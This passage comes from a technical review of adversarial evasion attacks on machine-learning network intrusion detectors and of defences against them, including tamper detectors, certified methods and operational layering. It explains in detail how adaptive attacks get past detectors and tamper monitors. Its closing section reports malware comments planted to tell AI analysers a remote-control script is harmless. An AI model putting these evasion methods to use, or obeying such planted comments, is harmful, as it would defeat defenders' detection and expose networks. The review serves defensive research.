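| Port scan | 97.7% | 35.6% |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 78.5% | 53.2% |
| Password guessing | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.9% | 33.1% |

The distributed flood was the hardest to hide because its original traffic was so far from normal. The adversarial attack cut the flood's anomaly score by more than 99.99%, but much of the traffic still scored above the threshold. Allowing fewer packets and less time usually lowered the evasion rate by 20 to 30 points.

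Kitsune was also an unusually easy target. When Han and colleagues kept its autoencoders but gave them statistics of whole flows instead of Kitsune's packet-based features, the evasion rate for botnet traffic fell from 99.4% to 38.9%. Across six types of model that used flow statistics, the rate ranged from 31% to 85%.

To test whether the attacks still worked, the researchers replayed the altered traffic against virtual machines. In the botnet case, malware scanned a local network and found the same eight open devices. The outcome stayed the same in all six cases, although the floods used less bandwidth and some attacks took longer. This is much better evidence than a consistency check. However, the researchers measured the replayed traffic's effect on the victim, not how the detector classified it, and the attacker prepared all the traffic beforehand.

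The same forward search would in principle work against a detector that uses traffic images. The attacker would change packets, use the software to generate the image and run a surrogate ViT on it. The useful changes would depend on the encoding. Against YaTC's images, for example, the attacker would have to rely on padding rather than delays. Neither Han and colleagues nor the more recent studies below tried this on a ViT that classifies traffic images.

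*PLAA*, from June 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a program by trial and error to alter a flow packet by packet. For each packet, the program chooses padding for the header and payload, the pause beforehand and any extra TCP flags. It never removes content or flags. After each packet, it gains reward if the detector's output moves towards "benign" and loses reward if the traffic's rate or packet lengths move away from the original. The attacker does not know the model but receives its output, which an intruder on a real network would rarely see.

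On average, 92.78% of the traffic that the detectors had caught escaped them once it was altered, across six types of detector and five kinds of attack. The lowest figure was 87.4%, for a slow denial-of-service attack. The researchers left out fast floods, arguing that these do not need to evade detection.

The evidence that the attacks still worked is weak, because You and colleagues measured how far the traffic had moved from the original instead of running the attacks. For scans that evaded a random forest, the average pause between packets changed by 82% and the rate by 37%. For password guessing that evaded one neural network, the rate changed by 76%. These changes may be harmless, but that can't be determined from the figures alone. Added flags are a particular concern because they instruct the receiver to act. An unwanted reset flag, for example, closes the connection. The researchers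 acknowledge that their evaluation relies heavily on datasets and plan to use real malicious traffic.

*NetGuise*, from October 2026, goes further towards a working network, but it targets classifiers that a censor might use to recognise and block an application from the first 30 packets of a connection, rather than intrusion detectors. These classifiers include a transformer that reads packet sequences. The attack makes blocked traffic resemble that of one particular permitted application. It can only pad and delay packets, without changing their number, order or direction. By default, padding can add at most 30% to the data, and delays can add at most 50% to the duration.

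The last step of the method converts every proposed change into a permitted one, so these limits always hold. Two earlier attacks in the same comparison produced valid traffic only 52.7% and 78.5% of the time.

The table gives the success rate when the attack could see all 30 packets in advance and when it had to settle each change as the packets came:

| Traffic | Whole window visible | One packet at a time |
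|---|---:|---:|
| Encrypted tunnels | 82.0% | 33.2% |
| Mobile applications | 81.8% | 5.6% |

The last column applies to a sender who reshapes live traffic, because later packets, including replies, do not exist yet. Most experiments on feature records give the attacker the complete flow, so they resemble the middle column. An intruder running a scripted attack would know its own future packets but not the replies, and might fall between the two. An intruder also only needs its traffic labeled "benign", not assigned to a particular application. The packet-by-packet success rates rose to 56.3% and 41.9% when any wrong class counted as a success, but a wrong class is not necessarily benign.

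The researchers also replayed 200 altered flows from the tunnel dataset through a test network and classified the resulting traffic. The attack still succeeded 80.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the same flows unaltered. The success rate fell by about 1.5 points for flows that relied mainly on padding to evade detection and by about 3 points for those that relied mainly on timing. The altered flows apparently came from the version of the attack that uses the whole window, so the test shows that the changes survive transmission but not that a sender could compute them in time.

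NetGuise and PANDA both alter timing, but NetGuise computes delays for packets, while PANDA computes changes to individual bits, where a shift of a microsecond can alter many pixels. NetGuise also uses a cooperating relay beyond the censor to pad and delay packets travelling in the other direction. Most intruders lack such a partner. Malware that reports to a server under the attacker's control could have one, but someone scanning a company's file server could not expect the server to pad and delay its replies.

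## Defences and how well they hold

Some defences against adversarial examples change how the model learns, and others look for signs of tampering in the input, come with a mathematical guarantee, or make the model smaller. In published tests, these defences often restore a model's accuracy almost completely. In many of the tests, however, the attacker computed the perturbation against the undefended model, so the results may not hold against an intruder who knows about the defence.

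### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after an attack has done its worst within the budget:

minimise over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the attack and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent. With ten attack steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

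Adversarial training protects a model only against changes that the training attack could make. Suppose malicious and benign flows differ by 0.05 in one feature and by 0.6 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the training attack can change each feature by at most 0.1, it can erase the first difference but not the second, so the model learns to rely on the second feature. It would do so even if that feature were the time-to-live field, whose starting value a sender can choose freely, because the training attack could not change the field enough to make it look benign.

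Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) tested the method on UNSW-NB15 flow statistics in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, which shares its main title with Heydari and Nyarko's paper. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.3 standard deviations.

| Training | Clean | Sign step | Projected gradient descent | Transferred attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
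| Ordinary | 94.2 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial | 94.9 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 38.3 |
| Adversarial, with layer weights | 95.0 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 42.5 |

Adversarial training roughly tripled accuracy under projected gradient descent without lowering it on clean data. But even the best result under attack was below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two classes. Accuracy against the strongest attack within the budget is probably lower still, because this attack took ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point and so could move a feature by only 0.10 from there, a third of the budget.

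The layer weights are also unlikely to work as intended. Nasir and colleagues measure how much an attack changes each layer's output, multiply this vulnerability score by a learned weight and add the result to the loss. Lowering the weight always lowers the loss, so the weights fell from 1 to about −19. A negative weight rewards vulnerability instead of penalising it. The improvement in the last row may come from other additions, such as the extra classifiers attached to the hidden layers.

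### An image-based detector with two defences

*Image-Based Dual Defense Strategy for Adversarially Robust IDS in Smart Agriculture*, by Saadouni, Gherbi and colleagues, reports much better figures. Their detector converts 138 flow records of 46 features each into a colour image, the same format DDoSViT uses. VGG16, a convolutional network trained on photographs, extracts features from the image, a search algorithm selects the useful ones, and a random forest assigns one of eight classes. The detector was 99.41% accurate on clean images from CICIoT2023.

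The first defence is a denoising autoencoder, trained on clean images, that rebuilds every incoming image before VGG16 processes it. This is meant to remove the perturbation. The second is a form of adversarial training in which the researchers made an adversarial copy of every training image in advance and retrained the forest on both versions. This is simpler than the min-max method because the attack does not adapt as the forest learns, and VGG16 is not retrained.

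The table shows accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.3, which is about 77 of 256 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The "gradient step" moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed amount.

| Defence | Gradient step | Sign step | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 26.3 | 17.6 | 50.7 |
| Retrained forest | 95.6 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Denoising | 50.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 |
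| Both | 96.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

With both defences, accuracy never fell below 96.50%, but the attacks did not take the autoencoder or the retrained forest into account. Saadouni and colleagues computed every perturbation on VGG16 alone, because a random forest has no gradient. They call the attacks white-box, but the experiment measures how well perturbations computed on one component transfer to the rest of the system.

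The undefended results also suggest that the strongest attack, projected gradient descent, was not working properly. Accuracy under this attack rose from 47.0% at a budget of 0.1 to 50.7% at 0.3. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a good search should do at least as much damage with it. The single sign step did far more damage than projected gradient descent, perhaps because the many-step attack fitted VGG16 too closely to transfer well to the forest.

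An adaptive attacker would compute the gradient through the autoencoder and VGG16 together, which is straightforward because both are neural networks. For the forest, the attacker could train a smooth surrogate or estimate a gradient from the forest's outputs. Such an attack might also produce perturbations that denoising cannot remove. The researchers probably altered the images after enlarging them for VGG16. If so, the perturbations would have broken the smooth pattern that enlargement creates, which an autoencoder trained on clean images can easily learn to restore. A change to the traffic itself would keep that pattern intact, so the autoencoder would be less likely to remove the change.

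The average obscures weaker results for two classes. Under the gradient step, the doubly defended system recognised 86.3% of password-guessing images and 90.6% of benign ones, compared with at least 98% for every other class. The researchers attribute the errors to overlap between these two classes, so the detector probably mistook some password guessing for benign traffic, which could help an intruder avoid detection.

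Processing took about 42 milliseconds per clean image, nearly all of it spent on denoising and running VGG16. That allows about 24 images, or 3,300 flow records, a second. By comparison, the traffic trace analysed in *immUNITY* contained more than 11,000 scan flows a second.

### Looking for tampering inside a vision transformer

A tamper detector flags inputs that appear altered and leaves the classifier unchanged. In intrusion detection, the flag could be useful in itself, since ordinary users have no reason to disguise their traffic.

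Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, compare an image with a partly rebuilt copy. A masked autoencoder, which is itself a transformer, hides a random half of the image patches and fills them in from the rest. The ViT then processes both versions. One measure compares how much attention the class token pays to each image patch, following that attention through the layers. The other compares the contents of the class token. Each is a Euclidean distance:

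*d*(*x*, *x*′) = √[(*a*₁ − *a*₁′)² + (*a*₂ − *a*₂′)² + …]

Here *a* contains the attention weights or class-token values for the original image *x*, and *a*′ contains those for the copy *x*′. Rebuilding the image should change these values little if the image is clean, but a lot if it disrupts an adversarial perturbation. Either distance can trigger the flag.

Sun and colleagues tested nine attacks on two ViTs and three collections of photographs. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The better of the two measures reached at least 0.90 for every combination of attack, ViT and collection, and usually more than 0.99. The measures complemented each other. Against Patch-Fool on one ViT, for example, the attention measure scored 0.99 and the class-token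 measure only 0.78.

ViTGuard trains its autoencoder without adversarial examples, but it is slow to run. Rebuilding an input took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for one run of the classifier, which has to run twice. The method also depends on the architecture. On CaiT, a variant that adds the class token only in its later layers, the attention measure scored between 0.69 and 0.79.

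Traffic images may be harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct than photographs. Nearby parts of a photograph resemble each other, and related flow statistics can also help predict one another, but the bytes of a well-encrypted payload cannot be predicted from their neighbours. The autoencoder would get those bytes wrong whether or not anyone had tampered with the packet.

*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler detector. It trains a single linear layer on the ViT's class token values to separate clean from adversarial images. In tests on ImageNet photographs with six attacks and three ViTs, it achieved AUC scores from 0.92 to 1, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for an older method. (The results include 0.9245 and 0.9311, although the abstract puts every score above 0.95.) Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector does not transfer well between models.

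The Protego paper also describes subtracting a clean image's features from those of its adversarial version. A defender receives only one version of each input, so this step could help only during training. The paper states that Protego can withstand adaptive attacks but reports no test of this. Attackers can easily account for its single linear layer because they can follow the layer's gradient directly.

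In *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks*, the tamper detector is part of the ViT. The model has a second special token next to the class token. Two small layers read this indicator token at the end and label the input clean or adversarial. Training uses both clean and attacked radio signals and combines two losses:

total loss = 0.1 × classification loss + 0.9 × tampering loss

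Processing 1,000 signals took 0.21 seconds with or without the extra token, while a separate tamper detector from earlier work took 2.43 seconds. However, developers must retrain the whole model to use the token, whereas they can add ViTGuard to an existing model.

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, try to repair an image instead of rejecting it. They turn each token's values into a probability distribution *p* and compare it with the average distribution *q* for clean images:

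divergence = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, and the divergence is zero only if *p* and *q* are equal. The method scrambles the most unusual tokens with randomly chosen transformations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested it against four kinds of adversarial patch on photographs and report accuracy within 2 to 3% of the level without patches.

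An intrusion detector would have to use this idea carefully, because an unusual token may be the evidence of the attack. If *q* came only from benign traffic, the defence could erase the statistics that reveal a flood. Scrambling eight tokens would also affect 22% of the 36 image patches in the VINCENT example, compared with about 4% of a typical photograph.

### Two tamper detectors built against PANDA

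*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* proposes two tamper detectors for PANDA, which disguises an intrusion by altering the timing bits in an image of packets. The first asks how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in the 32 timing columns:

*S* = error in the timing columns / total error

It flags the image if *S* is at least 0.160. The second trains a small autoencoder only on the timing bits of clean traffic and flags any 235-packet window that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

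| Tamper detector | Adversarial windows | Flagged | Clean windows | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of error in timing columns | 39,058 | 99.7% | 39,058 | 2 |
| Reconstruction of timing bits | 1,342 | 98.6% | 1,342 | 1 |

Overall detection was thus above 98% for both. On one device, a smart light bulb, the first tamper detector caught only 28% of the altered windows for port scans and 24% for service detection. It missed 111 windows in total, so these two cases can account for at most about 150 of the 39,058 windows. A device with few windows can be almost unprotected without visibly lowering the average.

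The first tamper detector also had an unusually easy task. Bunzel and Siwakoti tested it on altered images in memory and never turned those images back into packets. A program that only checked for timing bits other than 0 or 1 might have caught many of them. The second tamper detector examined traffic that had been saved as packets, but saving had removed most of the changes that hid the attack, so the original intrusion detector would probably have raised an alarm anyway. Neither test used traffic that had been saved as packets and still evaded the original intrusion detector.

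The low false-alarm counts need similar caution. There are as many clean windows as adversarial ones, and the researchers made an adversarial version of each malicious window. The "clean" windows may therefore be mostly unaltered intrusions, in which case the counts are weak evidence about false alarms on benign traffic.

The attacker in these tests did not know about either tamper detector. An attacker who did could evade the first one by adding error outside the timing columns. If an image has an error of 20 in the timing columns and 90 elsewhere, *S* is 20/110, or 0.18, and the first tamper detector flags it. Raising the error elsewhere to 110 lowers *S* to 20/130, or 0.15, and the image passes. But the higher total error may trigger the original detector, and only an adaptive test could show how hard it is to find a change that evades both detectors. Bunzel and Siwakoti also concede that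 an attacker could alter fields other than timing.

### What a guarantee covers

A certified defence proves that no perturbation in a stated set can change the model's verdict on a particular input. For a linear detector, the verdict is certified if the score is further from zero than the largest shift those perturbations can cause. In the earlier example of an enlarged image with random weight signs, the score is 1.0, so the verdict is certified against changes to the 78 features, which can shift the score by at most 0.03, but not against an attack on all the pixels, which can shift it by 1.5.

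Proofs for deep networks are harder. One approach for adversarial patches classifies many small pieces of an image separately and takes a vote. Suppose the model sees one vertical band of *b* columns at a time, at each of 224 positions, with bands at the right edge continuing on the left. An adversarial patch *m* columns wide can touch at most *m* + *b* − 1 bands. Each of those votes might switch from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The result is certified if

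votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2(*m* + *b* − 1)

With a patch 16 columns wide and bands of 19 columns, a prediction is certified only if the winning class leads by more than 68 votes. A vote of 140 to 60 meets this condition. A vote of 120 to 70 is too close to certify, although there may be no attack that could overturn it.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe two groups that adapted this approach to ViTs. One group, Salman and colleagues, kept accuracy close to normal and made the method much faster. Another defence, PatchCleanser, covers parts of an image in two rounds and works with any classifier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think certified methods still require a lot of computation, and often special architectures or training.

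These methods were designed for photographs in which the attacker controls a small region. In YaTC's byte image, an intruder acting as the client may have sent three of the five packets. If each packet had one vote, the intruder could influence three votes, so certification would require a lead of more than six, which is impossible with only five votes.

Guarantees with a perturbation budget have a different problem, because one value of *ε* has to cover features of different kinds. With a budget of 0.03, a guarantee doesn't cover flipping a yes-or-no feature or adding two small packets to the ten-packet flow described earlier, but it does cover fractional packet counts. The defender may lose accuracy to protect against impossible inputs and still be exposed to changes an attacker can easily make.

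Giving each feature its own perturbation budget would help, but it would not capture the links between features. A guarantee that matched the threat would cover *S*(*t*), the set of all packet sequences that an intruder could send and that would still carry out the attack. These sequences can include insertions and delays of many sizes, so no simple limit on pixel changes describes the set.

A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, not that it is correct. A detector that labels every flow benign is perfectly robust in this sense and easy to certify, though it misses every attack.

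### Simpler models and fewer features

In their May 2026 study of about 2,200 configurations, elShehaby and Matrawy ask whether a network intrusion detector needs an explicit defence. They recommend a network with one hidden layer, about 30 features and the ReLU activation function, which they compared with adversarially trained networks that had four and five hidden layers and used all 123 features. At the largest perturbation budget, 0.5 standard deviations, attacks succeeded against the simple network less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than 50% and 60% of the time against the deeper networks with ReLU, and almost always against the deeper networks with the other two activation functions.

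The simple network also trained in about 8 seconds, compared with 26 and 37 seconds for ordinary training of the deeper ones. It did slightly worse on clean traffic, where about 90 in every 10,000 of its alerts were false, compared with two in 10,000 for a five-layer network with the same 30 features.

The comparison does not show that simplicity can replace adversarial training, because the networks differed in depth, number of features and training, and the simple network was not also tested with adversarial training. A defender might do best by adversarially training a simple network.

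Gradient masking by ReLU may also explain some of the simple network's apparent robustness, since all three attacks in the study used gradients. An attack that doesn't use gradients would test this.

Attacks that failed against the shallow network often still reduced its confidence considerably, which could prompt operators to look more closely. The deepest network gave wrong answers with little loss of confidence, so its mistakes would not prompt the same check.

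The obvious way to simplify image-based detectors is to stop enlarging the images. This might improve measured robustness more than real security, because a sender could never independently change the pixels that enlarging adds.

Removing features that a sender can freely change would counter the intruder more directly. elShehaby and Matrawy selected features by how well they separate the classes, which may keep some of the features that are easiest to manipulate. They have separately proposed a "perturb-ability score" to reduce evasion.

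### Which defences faced an adaptive attack

An attack computed without regard to a defence tests whether old perturbations still work. The defender needs to know whether any perturbation works, including one chosen to get past the defence. With a tamper detector *D* that raises a flag at a threshold *τ*, the attacker needs an altered input *x*′ that meets two conditions at once:

*C*(*x*′) = benign, and *D*(*x*′) < *τ*

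Attackers commonly add a term for the tamper detector to the attack's loss and adjust that term's weight until the input fools both the intrusion detector and the tamper detector.

| Defence | What the attack took into account | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Nasir and colleagues) | The trained network | Yes, but with a restricted search |
| Denoising and retrained forest (Saadouni and colleagues) | VGG16 only | No |
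| ViTGuard (Sun and colleagues) | Classifier, autoencoder and both measures | Yes |
| Protego (Wu and colleagues) | Classifier only | No |
| Indicator token | Both outputs of the model | Yes |
| Two PANDA tamper detectors | Surrogate autoencoder only | No |
| Simpler models (elShehaby and Matrawy) | The network, through gradients only | Not against masked gradients |

ViTGuard tested its defence against an adaptive attacker who knew the whole system and added terms for attention and the class token to a strong existing attack. Without ViTGuard, this attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images. With thresholds that flagged 1% of clean images, the attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 24.3% and 11.6% of images, which is 44% and 27% of those that fooled the classifier.

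Stricter thresholds, which flagged 5% of clean images, cut attack success rates to 6.7% and 5.6%. In the hypothetical test with 99,000 benign flows, raising the share flagged from 1% to 5% would increase the number flagged from 990 to 4,950.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack failed, but a stronger one might do better. The ordinary version of the same attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on both datasets to less than 1%, so trying to avoid detection made the adaptive version much weaker. ViTGuard also chooses at random which patches to hide, which makes its gradient noisy. An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging over many random choices, a technique that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe for adversarial patches that must work in many positions.

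An adaptive attack that took the indicator token into account almost never succeeded with a single gradient step, but projected gradient descent with the same information succeeded 32% of the time. In both tests, the perturbation had the same power as the background noise, a tenth of the signal's. At that power, projected gradient descent succeeded almost 100% of the time against four other models and defences, so the token helped considerably, but testing it with the single step alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

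Even 32% may be too low. As printed, the attack raises the loss for the label "adversarial". The gradient of that loss is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the tamper detector gives to "adversarial". Once *p* reaches 0.99, this factor is only 0.01, so the gradient gives the attack almost no guidance on how to escape detection. Lowering the loss for "clean" would aim at the same result, but the factor would be *p*, or 0.99, so the attack would keep working when the tamper detector is confident.

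Both adaptive tests of tamper detectors altered digital inputs, photographs in one and radio signals in the other. Against an intrusion detector that uses traffic images, an adaptive attacker would have to change packets, rebuild the image and test it against both the classifier and the tamper detector on each attempt. The limits on real traffic would make this search harder, but they also rule out some signs that tamper detectors rely on, such as timing bits that are neither 0 nor 1.

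## What the attacks mean for running a cyber defence

The damage an intruder can do after fooling a detector depends on how the organisation uses the detector's output, and on what else might detect or stop the intruder.

### Detectors in working networks

As of December 2026, no published study appears to document an organisation using a ViT on traffic images in its working defences. The ViT detectors in the research literature are prototypes tested on recorded traffic. A commercial product could contain such a model without outsiders knowing, since vendors do not have to publish their designs.

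Other kinds of machine learning are in operational use. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that defenders use AI tools to analyse network traffic. Image classifiers also protect people every day, but they classify actual pictures. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) describes how Google added a convolutional image classifier to Chrome's phishing detector. The detector reports millions of phishing attacks a week. A phishing page has to resemble the page it imitates, a limit that does not apply to traffic images.

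Security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems, have been slow to adopt detectors based on machine learning. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites practitioner studies that attribute this to unreliable alarms and to models that nobody can test adequately for high-security environments. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that Sommer and Paxson described the same reluctance more than ten years ago and blamed the serious consequences of errors, the great variability of traffic and the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which presents an open-source detector for organisations with few resources, finds that the gap between academic prototypes and production systems persists, partly because attacks are much rarer in real traffic than academic datasets suggest.

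### Why the number of alarms would not reveal evasion

Because attacks are rare, evasion is also hard to notice. Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. The second column of figures shows what happens if half the attacks that the detector would have caught evade it.

| Alarms per day | No evasion | Half of detected attacks evade |
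|---|---:|---:|
| True alarms | 990 | 495 |
| False alarms | 99,990 | 99,990 |
| Total | 100,980 | 100,485 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.98% | 0.49% |

The detector now misses 505 malicious flows a day instead of 10, but the total number of alarms has fallen by only 0.5%. If ordinary traffic grew by 1%, it would add about 1,000 false alarms, twice as many as the evasion removed. Even with perfectly steady traffic and independent errors, the number of false alarms would vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 315:

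√(9,999,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 315

A drop of 495 or more would then occur by chance on about one day in 17.

The share of alarms that turn out to be real is more informative, because it halves. If analysts checked 500 randomly chosen alarms a day, they would find about five attacks a day before the evasion and two or three afterwards. Over several weeks they could notice the difference, but they could not tell whether intruders were hiding better or attacking less. Replaying known attacks would help only if those attacks were disguised in the same way, because the model has not changed and would still catch the undisguised versions.

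No team could check every alarm in this example. Checking 100,980 alarms a day at five minutes each would take about 8,400 hours, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. *ConCap* (2025), which describes a tool for generating test traffic, notes that operations centres are already overwhelmed with false alarms. An operator would have to raise the alarm threshold, group related alarms or discard most alarms.

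A lower false positive rate would also make evasion easier to see. At 0.01%, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If it still caught 990 attacks, losing half of them would cut total alerts by about 25%. A higher threshold normally lowers recall too, so a real detector would probably catch fewer than 990.

A detector can also lose recall without any adversary. Ariffin (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, warns that a detector trained on a fixed snapshot of traffic degrades unnoticed after deployment and misses intrusions as a result. Retraining on the full history is impractical for an operations centre because the history keeps growing and labels are expensive. An operator who noticed a drop in recall would have to work out whether changing traffic or deliberate evasion had caused it.

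### Advising, blocking and standing alone

When a detector only advises analysts, a successful evasion removes one alert. Analysts may still find the intrusion in a server's logs or at a later stage of the attack. False alarms waste analysts' time but do not interrupt anyone else's work. The weakness is delay, since an alert has no effect until somebody reads it.

If the detector in the example instead blocked every flow it labelled malicious, it would stop 990 attacks and cut off 99,990 legitimate flows a day. In an organisation with 10,000 users, that is about ten broken connections per user per day. Blocking the sender's address instead of the single flow would do more harm, because one false alarm could then stop everything that person was doing. Blocking also gives an intruder some feedback on which disguises work.

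As a compromise, an operator can block only when the model is very confident and send less certain cases to analysts. This reduces accidental harm but offers little protection against an adversarial example that the model confidently labels benign, because analysts never see it.

If the detector is the only control, every evasion lets an attack through. In the example, the number of malicious flows that reach their targets rises from 10 to 505 a day, and defenders may have no other record from which to reconstruct what happened. No measured recall for a ViT detector is high enough to justify using it as the only control, since an intruder may need only one successful flow.

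An attacker can also try to cause false alarms. The simplest method is to forge the sender's address on the packets of a port scan. If the network does not filter forged packets and the system blocks the apparent sender, the block cuts off whoever really uses that address, perhaps a supplier or a branch office. The attacker gets no replies to the forged packets but does not need them. This method requires no knowledge of the model, and it works better when the detector recognises scans more reliably. An attacker can also get other people blocked without forgery by attacking from an address that many people share.

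Attackers can also exploit detectors that combine several flows into one image. Yang and Shami's detector labels an image of 60 flow records as an attack even if only one record is malicious. A system that blocked every flow in such an image could interrupt 59 legitimate flows for each malicious one.

Computed perturbations can also cause false alarms, as they did with Heydari and Nyarko's transformer. But that attack altered the features of benign flows directly, so its results overstate how many legitimate users an outsider could cut off.

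An intruder can mount a slower version of the attack by poisoning the recent traffic on which a detector retrains. NIST (2025) describes how Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate e-mail. After training on them, the filter flagged more legitimate messages as spam. An intruder could try the same on a network by launching conspicuous attacks that share incidental features with a business application. A few well-disguised flows would not show up in standard performance measures, although NIST notes that poisoning of this general kind usually does, because it degrades the whole model.

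### What other layers add

In the earlier example, an intruder uses an office computer to scan 1,000 ports on a file server. A firewall that lets office computers reach only the file-sharing port blocks most of the scan, however the ViT classifies the traffic. Snort's scan module counts refused connections, and padding packets does not change that count. Monitoring software on the server can record the connection attempts and, if the intruder gets in, which files they open. These controls rely on different evidence, so there is no particular reason to expect a perturbation computed against a traffic image to defeat them.

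How the operator combines detectors matters as much as their number. Suppose a second detector also has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the two make independent errors, and evasion halves only the ViT's recall. The table shows the results for the same 10 million flows.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms per day | Recall before evasion | Recall after evasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
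| ViT alone | 99,990 | 99.0% | 49.5% |
| Either detector | 198,980 | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| Both detectors | 1,000 | 98.0% | 49.0% |

Requiring both detectors to agree removes almost all the false alarms, which makes it attractive for automatic blocking, but an intruder then has to fool only one of them. Raising an alarm when either detector responds nearly cancels the effect of the evasion but doubles the number of false alarms.

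The figures for "either detector" depend heavily on the two detectors' errors being independent. If the disguise fools both detectors on the same flows, recall falls to about 50% even under that rule. Two neural networks trained on the same benchmark may well share weaknesses. NIST reports that combining several types of data, such as images and text, does not necessarily make a model more robust either, and that researchers have found efficient ways to attack several types at once.

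Even very different detection layers can fail together. A very slow scan can stay below Snort's threshold and spread its flows over so many traffic images that no image shows a pattern. Encryption hides content from both signatures and byte images. If an overloaded sensor drops packets, every detector that reads from it misses them.

A stolen password may be the most serious cause of several defences failing at once. Access control admits the intruder, no signature matches an ordinary login, and the traffic can look like an employee's. GAO describes a case from February 2026 in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services and stolen credentials to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. Requiring a second login step would have addressed that attack more directly than better traffic classification.

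*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's layered spam-detection system. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker cannot easily tell which change to a message affected the outcome. A network operator could likewise use a ViT to examine traffic that methods needing less computation have not settled, although a delayed decision is more acceptable for spam than for an intrusion.

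### How real attackers evade detection

Most experiments on evasion assume an attacker who computes gradients or makes many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simpler tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients.

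Their case study of a commercial phishing detector supports this, since the attackers used simple image edits that are decades old. As another example of simple evasion, NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Both cases involve image classifiers, but the images show web pages and faces, not traffic.

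Skilled attackers may not need an algorithm either. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winning team submitted last, so an attacker in a hurry might prefer the method that needs more queries. Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to argue that counting queries ignores human effort.

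This evidence does not rule out gradient attacks on network detectors. A successful evasion may raise no alarm, leaving no incident to report. The phishing pages also came from cases that the model had marked as uncertain, so the sample excludes pages that the model confidently accepted, which is the result a strong computed attack aims for. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the 100 adversarial pages from the case study, adds that the attackers' actual strategy is difficult to verify. The pages do not give a reliable evasion rate either, because Apruzzese and colleagues report about 9,000 uncertain samples and NIST reports 4,600. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

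For network detectors, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially hard when the model keeps changing, which earlier assessments had overlooked. elShehaby and Matrawy think the most practical attacks are blind changes, which need no access to the model. An intruder might pad packets or slow down a scan without knowing whether this will evade the detector. An operator should worry about these attacks first, because anyone can try them. Attackers can also search more systematically without gradients, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that real attackers might use random trial and error.

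Recent reports show attackers adapting to defenders' use of AI. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes malware that carries written instructions for any AI system that analyses it. Cisco's threat research group, Cisco Talos, where Fetterman works, collected 84 such samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family, FRUITSHELL, contained a comment telling language models that the file only generated prime numbers and so did not need analysis. The script actually gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Over the next 15 months, at least four other attackers copied the comment word for word into nine more scripts.

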